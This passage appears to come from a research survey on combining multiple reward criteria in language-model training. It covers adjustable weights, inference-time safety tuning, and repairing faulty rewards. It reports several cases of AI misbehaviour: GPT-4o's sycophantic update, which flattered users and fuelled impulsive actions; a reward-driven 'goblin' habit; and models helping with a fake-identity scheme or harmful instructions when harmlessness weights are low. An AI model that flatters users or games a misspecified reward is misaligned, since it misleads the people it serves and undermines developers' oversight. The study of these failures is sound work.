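This is also the best policy for the weighted sum. If training were perfect, mixing policies and mixing rewards would therefore produce the same answers, and a high score on one criterion could still make up for a low score on another. The failure policy limits this compensation, but its weight was only 0.05 in the test of the controls. The equivalence is exact only for whole answers, and combining logits one word at a time approximates it.

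Any advantage of PRISM must then come mainly from easier training and adjustable weights. Liang and colleagues compared it with GDPO and with GRPO on a sum or product of the rewards. On science questions, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 62.7 overall with PRISM, versus 45.0 with GDPO, the best alternative. Most of that gap came from formatting. On the harder of the two tests, the model used the right format 81.3% of the time with PRISM and 27.7% with the best alternative, while accuracy was 33.0% and 30.8%. With the larger Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, PRISM's overall lead was only 0.6 points. Across three sets of prompts, that model also scored slightly higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness with PRISM than with the alternatives.

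The paper tested the controls on tasks that required calling external tools, giving each of three criteria in turn a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Correctness, format and length each scored highest when they had the largest weight, so there was a trade-off between them. The effect on correctness may be small, since its highest value was 31.5%, compared with 31.1% in the paper's main results on the same tasks. Three settings are too few to show how the model behaves with weights near the extremes.

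### Choosing among finished answers

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged. Their method, LARA, can work with several ways of generating text. In the simplest, the model writes several answers, a reward model scores their helpfulness, a cost model scores their harm, and the system returns the answer with the highest value of:

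reward − λ × cost

Suppose the model writes three replies to a risky question:

| Reply | Reward | Cost | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.6 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3.2 | −1 |
| Careful explanation | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Refusal | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2.2 | 5 |

The system gives the detailed instructions at λ = 0, the careful explanation at 0.6 and the refusal at 2.

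The operator sets a limit on the average cost, as in Safe RLHF, and LARA calculates λ from it. Raising λ never increases the average cost, so a simple search over sample prompts finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. To change the limit, the operator repeats the search without retraining anything.

Chittepu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. For Llama, the search selected λ = 0.6 because smaller values broke the limit and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. With that λ, choosing among finished answers gave a better balance than methods that steer each word, but Safe RLHF gave the best balance.

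These results come from trained reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, changing λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to something like a halo effect, because GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the trained models. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings did rise steadily with λ under one of the word-by-word methods. Its ratings can therefore reflect the difference when it is large enough.

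### Training on written criticism

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace scores with written criticism. They argue that a score loses too much information, since a correct but redundant answer and a concise one full of typos might both get 0.8.

In their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B answers a problem and GPT-5-nano criticizes the answer. Qwen then learns to reproduce the answer when it sees both the problem and the criticism. Later, a user adds a favourable criticism, such as "correct and clear", to a new problem, and the model writes an answer that would deserve it:

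probability of an answer ∝ original probability × probability that it would receive this criticism

In a further stage, the model writes answers to match favourable criticisms, GPT-5-nano criticizes those answers, and the model trains on the new pairs.

With written criticism, average accuracy across five sets of mathematics problems rose from 27.0% to 38.7%, while GRPO using GPT-5-nano's scores reached 38.4%. Written criticism can work as well as a single reward, but it didn't clearly work better. In a separate comparison, criticism in the style of a casual user gave 32.8%, and criticism in the style of a professional reviewer gave 35.3%.

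The method still relies partly on numerical scores and correctness checks for selection. GPT-5-nano also scores each answer, and the researchers use these scores to decide which criticisms count as favourable. In the first stage, they discard problems on which all eight sampled answers were right or all were wrong, then pick one right and one wrong answer from each remaining problem. Luo and colleagues also show that the ideal policy maximizes a single number whose meaning depends on the user's words: the log probability of receiving the chosen criticism, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

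Changing the criticism had side effects. On one set of problems, accuracy was 68.5% with a favourable criticism and 17.1% with a very unfavourable one. A criticism that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%, but accuracy fell to 53.9%. The model imitates answers that received similar criticism, so if those answers were wrong more often, its own answers probably are too. Praise for conciseness made answers keep getting shorter during training, so the researchers removed such criticisms, although many users would want to control length.

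### Costs and untested settings

Averaging models takes little computation if the settings rarely change, but Gupta and colleagues warn that recomputing the parameters for every query takes much more. In Shen and colleagues' tests, two output heads increased response time by 13% and memory use by 7%. Scoring candidates for each step took about four times as long as random sampling. PRISM's memory use and computation grow with the number of policies, and three criteria require four branches. LARA doesn't require further training of the language model, but it has to generate and score several answers to each query.

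Testing may cost more than running the system. If weights vary in steps of 0.1 and add up to one, there are 11 settings for two criteria, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Testing each of the 1,001 settings on 1,000 prompts would take about a million answers, compared with 1,000 for a model with fixed weights, and a developer would have to repeat the tests after every update.

The model also won't have been trained on most settings. When parameters are averaged, every mixture is a model that nobody trained. A model that reads weights from its prompt can be trained on many combinations, but with ten criteria there are more than 92,000. Similarly, LARA's λ is reliable only if users' prompts resemble those used in the search. Smooth results at tested settings offer some reassurance, but the counselling vector's effect on honesty would have been easy to miss if nobody had measured honesty.

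### Who should hold the controls

Users can reasonably control the criteria that mainly affect themselves. A beginner and an expert who ask what gravity is may want different levels of complexity, and neither loses anything when the other gets a different answer.

Harmlessness often protects people other than the user. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With a weight of 0.2 on harmlessness, an earlier method helped the user invent a résumé and qualifications, while their own model advised against the plan. The bank and its customers would be harmed but have no say in the weight, which is a good reason not to let the user set it. Operators may also profit from a lower weight, so the same argument can justify a minimum that they can't change.

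Users can lower harmlessness even when its control is hidden from them. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for harmlessness, 0.3 for correctness and 0.3 for warmth. If a user raises warmth to 0.6 and the system rescales the other two to keep the total at one, the harmlessness weight falls to 0.23. Harmlessness can also fall when its weight is fixed. In the preference vector experiments, adding the counselling vector lowered harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.91 even though the harmlessness coefficient stayed the same. An operator would have to test the harmlessness limit at every setting open to users, or check each finished answer with a filter that the settings don't affect.

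No one can enforce such limits on a model that people can download and modify. Someone who has a harmlessness vector can subtract it as easily as add it. Liang and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases preference vectors also test them for safety and provide usage guidelines, but neither measure would stop a determined user.

It is also uncertain whether people could set the weights to get what they want. Researchers chose the settings in all these experiments, so the results show only how models respond to the controls. Even Liang and colleagues had no principled way to choose their coefficients, so they tried a range of values and settled on 1.

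Dawes's finding that people choose relevant factors well but combine them badly suggests that many users would struggle to set numerical weights. The numbers also have no consistent effect. Changing SteerLM's verbosity setting nearly tripled answer length, while moving all the weight between two output heads changed very little. Users who pick between replies written at different settings don't need to know what a weight of 0.55 does, but they have to read several answers, and a choice made on one question might not suit the next.

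## Finding and correcting a mistake later

Developers sometimes discover a bad trade-off only after release. They then have to work out which part of the reward caused it and how much of the system to rebuild. How hard that is depends on what they kept from earlier stages.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

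ChatGPT's training already combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

When a reward is a simple sum of signals, new signals that wouldn't change which answer scores higher if added individually can do so together. Suppose the primary signal puts a frank answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of three new signals puts the flattering answer 0.4 points ahead. If a developer adds any one of the new signals, the frank answer still leads by 0.6. If all three are added, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so testing the changes one at a time would miss the problem.

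The case can't show how much the combining rule was to blame. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish the weights or a comparison of training with and without the new signal. Some of the changes, such as the fresher data, didn't involve the reward.

OpenAI had separate reward signals but still missed the model's sycophancy, because none of its deployment tests tracked it. Results generally looked good both on fixed sets of prompts and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so the test probably shared the new reward's bias towards agreeable answers.

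Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The best warning was therefore an overall impression that wasn't tied to any specific criterion.

### What the developer has kept

A developer may have only overall judgments, or every answer's score on each criterion, or a separately trained reward model for each criterion. The table gives the simplest fix for each of four kinds of fault.

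| Fault | Only overall judgments | Stored score profiles | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Relabel the affected pairs | Recalculate the totals | Change the weight |
| Biased criterion | Find the pattern and relabel | Score that criterion again | Replace that model |
| Missing criterion | Ask raters to judge again with it in mind | Score stored answers on the new criterion | Train one more model |
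| Changed judge | Judge the answers again | Correct the criteria that shifted | Replace the affected judge |

These repairs change the reward, but the policy's parameters still reflect the old one, so the developer usually has to retrain the policy. Restoring an older model avoids retraining and works with any kind of reward.

### A wrong weight

Answer B narrowly beat answer A when correctness had a weight of 0.3. If the developer later raises the weight to 0.5, they can recompute the result from the stored scores and see that A now wins, which they couldn't do if they had recorded only the verdict.

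Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found a mistake in UltraFeedback, a large dataset of answers rated by a language model. Some answers had the highest overall score, 10, alongside a very negative written critique. Argilla replaced the overall scores with averages of the stored ratings on separate criteria. This required no new ratings, although its staff checked several hundred examples by hand.

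Argilla reports that the preferred answer changed in about half of all cases. Its staff had identified only about 2,000 faulty examples by then, far too few to explain so many changes in a dataset with some 240,000 rated answers, so most of the changes probably came from the new rule itself. Argilla then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the new preferences. This model beat Zephyr-7B-beta, a similar model, on a standard test.

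Without stored scores, a developer can still search the overall judgments for patterns. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to do this without choosing the criteria in advance:

1. They convert both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other.
2. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe each difference with about four of 32 features.
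3. A language model reads examples of each feature and names it, for instance "uses emojis".
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

They applied this to votes from LMArena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. Refusals had the largest effect, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the clearest examples, voters chose an answer that complied with a toxic request over one that rightly refused. A developer who wants a safe model would say these votes give safety too little weight.

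Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), with no clear loss on other subjects. So a developer can at least partly correct a wrong weight using only overall judgments. But the correction meant overwriting people's choices, and the reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

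Separate reward models make changing a weight trivial, and a policy with adjustable weights may not need retraining either.

### A biased criterion

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", mostly in metaphors, rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. A few months later, staff noticed that the habit was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

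To find the cause, staff collected answers to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared their rewards. The reward for a nerdy style stood out, scoring the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the words themselves earned the extra reward. Changing only the word in each answer would have tested that. Still, the comparison narrowed the search to one signal. With only the total reward, staff could have learned that answers mentioning goblins scored well, but not which part of the reward to remove.

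Removing the reward didn't undo its effects. OpenAI had applied it only to the Nerdy personality during training, but mentions of goblins had risen by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. Answers with creature words had also entered the examples that later models learn to imitate. OpenAI filtered these examples, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Staff therefore added an instruction to suppress the habit to the model's prompt in Codex, the company's coding tool.

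A developer who has stored score profiles can make a similar diagnosis and then rescore only the biased criterion. This works only if the bias is confined to that criterion. If a halo effect has made confident answers look both more correct and more helpful, rescoring correctness leaves the bias in the helpfulness scores.

With only overall judgments, it can be hard to tell whether a pattern is a bias at all. In a dataset called Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Reading the pairs suggested that this was because sustainability had little to do with the prompts. The annotators weren't especially hostile to environmentalism, since 75% of them identified as centrist or left-leaning. The labels could therefore be right, and a reward model trained on them could still learn to mark down sustainability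 when a user had asked about it. Relabelling wouldn't fix that, but adding prompts where sustainability matters might.

### A missing criterion

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a reward leaves out something people care about. In their example, the designer of a recommendation system values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community:

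true value = revenue + engagement + diversity + well-being

Users have limited attention, which the example represents with a limit on the sum of squares:

revenue² + engagement² + diversity² + well-being² ≤ 100

Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designer rewards only those two. Suppose the system starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being, and none of the four can fall below zero:

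| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, but the true value rises and then falls below its starting point. A developer who checked halfway would conclude that the reward was working.

The general theorem says that optimizing any fixed reward that omits at least one attribute eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level. It needs several assumptions:

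- People prefer more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so raising one attribute indefinitely means lowering another indefinitely.
- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns on each attribute help to ensure this.
- An omitted attribute can fall low enough for its loss to outweigh the gains. In the table, the floor at zero limits the damage.
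- The system keeps optimizing until the reward is as high as it can go.

Language model training often doesn't meet the last assumption, because developers stop early and penalize drift from the starting model. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) raised a similar concern about how well the results apply to current systems. In the rubric experiments, appropriateness fell in medicine but rose in writing. Training can therefore harm a criterion that the reward omits, but a run of ordinary length won't always do so.

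Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. One is to prevent the system from changing the omitted attributes. A penalty for drifting from the starting model does this crudely, since it also discourages improvements. The other is to keep revising the reward so that it covers the attributes people would currently gain most from improving. In the example, that means rewarding revenue and engagement at first and stopping when all four attributes reach 5.

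A reward that covers only two attributes at a time can reach the best possible state if people keep revising it and the system holds every omitted attribute exactly constant. At every step, people have to choose the attribute most worth raising and the one least worth keeping. A short list that people keep revising can therefore do better than a longer fixed one. But people need to know how much they value every attribute, including the omitted ones, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is difficult.

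Reweighting stored profiles cannot add a criterion that was never scored, although an overall judgment can reflect a quality that nobody listed. UltraFeedback's raw labels cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but not safety. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) tested the effect of this omission on the version of the dataset that reduces each prompt to a chosen and a rejected answer. On 500 random pairs, two general-purpose reward models agreed with the dataset's choice 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a safety score from ArmoRM agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly less than chance.

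Many ordinary pairs may not differ in safety, which would pull agreement towards 50%. Even so, a developer shouldn't expect a model trained on these labels to prefer the safer answer. The audit needed no new human ratings, because a safety scorer trained on other data already existed.

OpenAI later treated sycophancy as a missing criterion. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, it promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. For GPT-5, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts was 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so these figures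 don't isolate the effect of the new reward. However, OpenAI says that changing a system prompt has less effect than changing the training.

### A judge that has changed

A judge can change when a supplier updates the language model, new raters join, or someone rewrites the instructions. The simplest check is to have the judge rescore a fixed set of old answers. Overall judgments show only whether its verdicts have changed, while score profiles also show which criteria have shifted.

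The effect of a shift in scores depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a new judge gives every answer one point less for clarity. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so training on a plain sum doesn't change as long as the same judge scores the whole group. But a gate that requires 2 points for clarity now rejects answer B as well as answer A. Mixing old and new scores in one dataset also makes the older answers look clearer than they are. Adding a point to the new clarity scores would fix both problems. If the new judge also ranks answers differently on clarity, no such correction works, and the developer has to score the old answers again.

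A developer can avoid a supplier's updates to a judge by training a reward model on the old judge's scores and continuing to use that model. The reward model's scores may still become less accurate as the policy changes.

When a model judge disagrees with people, either may be wrong. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a language model with web access to check factual claims, and its verdicts matched human checkers' 75% of the time. When staff read the disagreements, they found the model tended to catch more errors than the people did. If agreement with human raters falls after an update, the judge may have become worse or better, and someone has to read the disputed cases to find out.

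### Learning from both kinds of judgment

Separate scores may also prevent some faults by making a reward model harder to exploit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network with two outputs. The first gives an overall reward and is trained on pairs of answers marked better and worse. The second predicts scores on separate criteria, such as those in HelpSteer2. Training reduces the sum of the two outputs' errors, so both kinds of judgment shape how the network represents an answer.

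The experiments used reward models built on Gemma-2B and prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the reference quality scores. One experiment trained a policy with PPO, and the other chose the best of up to 405 finished answers.

Training a separate reward model for each of the two kinds of judgment and combining their outputs worked fairly well under PPO. The combined models did worse than an ordinary single reward model at choosing among finished answers, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to inaccurate scores on the separate criteria. Joint training beat the alternatives in both tests.

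The table shows accuracy on RewardBench after training on 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2's scores. "Alone" means the model learned from only one of the two datasets.

| Base model | Output used | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Overall reward | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-2B | Average of the criteria | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Average of the criteria | 66.0 | 79.9 |

In the policy tests, using the overall output alone worked about as well as averaging it with the criterion scores. This supports collecting separate scores even if the policy is trained on one number, because the scores improve the model that produces that number.

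Part of the gain on RewardBench could come from more data, but in the test with unfamiliar prompts, the researchers used only scored answers that also appeared in the pairs, so joint training added scores but no new answers. A more serious limitation is that the reference model had itself learned from overall preferences. If those preferences favour flattery, the reference scores might too.

Zhang and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that

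average criterion score ≥ c × overall reward − ε

where c and ε are constants. A high overall reward therefore guarantees a minimum average across the criteria. The proof assumes that the two kinds of judgment tend to agree, and it protects only the average, so an answer could still score very badly on safety.

### Separate reward models or a merged one

In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) worked with legal experts to divide the quality of Chinese legal answers into three broad criteria: style, content (the relevant people, facts, statutes and decisions) and reasoning. They then trained a separate reward model for each criterion, all from the same starting model.

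Running three models takes a lot of compute, so the three were also merged into one by adding all three sets of parameter changes to the starting model. The similarity between these sets averaged no more than 0.03, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, which suggested that they could be added without much interference.

The table compares how well the models pick the better answer. For style, the figures show how often a model picked the genuine text over a generated one. For the other two criteria, they show the quality of the answer it picked from five candidates.

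| Criterion | Random choice | Separate model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 50.00 | 81.75 | 69.75 |
| Content | 49.63 | 66.32 | 65.77 |
| Reasoning | 45.41 | 50.46 | 46.84 |

The merged model kept nearly all of the improvement over random choice for content, but only 62% of it for style and 28% for reasoning. Small overlap between the parameter changes was therefore a poor predictor of whether the merged model would work.

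Separate models are also easier to repair. If the experts find a mistake in how the content model treats statutes, Cai and colleagues can retrain that model and leave the other two alone. With the merged model, they would have to merge the models again and retest the result on all three criteria.

Cai and colleagues trained a separate policy for each criterion and measured its improvement on that criterion, so the study doesn't show that the three rewards work well together in training. A policy that learned to write in a better legal style could have reasoned worse without affecting its reported score.

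### Whether readable scores are transparent

A criterion's name can suggest more than its score measures. The style reward in LexReward includes "subjective word control", whose stated purpose is to encourage objective language. The formula compares how often subjective words appear relative to one another in an answer and in real court judgments, so an answer that used every subjective word twice as often would get the same score. "Sentence structure" compares the average and spread of sentence lengths with those in real judgments, so a muddled sentence of typical length does not lower the score.

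A list of equal weights can be just as misleading if one criterion has most of the influence on the result in practice. Scores shaped by the same halo effect can also look like several independent reasons for a verdict.

Movva and colleagues tested whether people could understand the features their method found. Three outside machine learning researchers looked at 47 features that predicted people's choices and found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. In 60.4% of cases, an annotator's written explanation also matched at least one feature active for the pair they judged, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

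These results are encouraging, but the features captured only 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. A developer who checked every feature on the list could still miss a bias that the features don't capture. The features also only correlate with people's choices, so removing one from the answers might not change those choices.

People may also consider a list helpful without being able to use it to find a fault. A better study would plant a known bias in a reward, give some reviewers the separate scores and others only the total, and compare how many in each group found the bias. The goblin investigation is the closest real example, but it had no comparison group. Staff found the responsible signal by comparing rewards, but only after users and employees had noticed the goblins.

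Developers can test individual scores more directly by editing answers, as in the tests for halo. For example, they could add subjective words to a legal answer and check whether the "subjective word control" score falls while the scores for content and reasoning stay the same.
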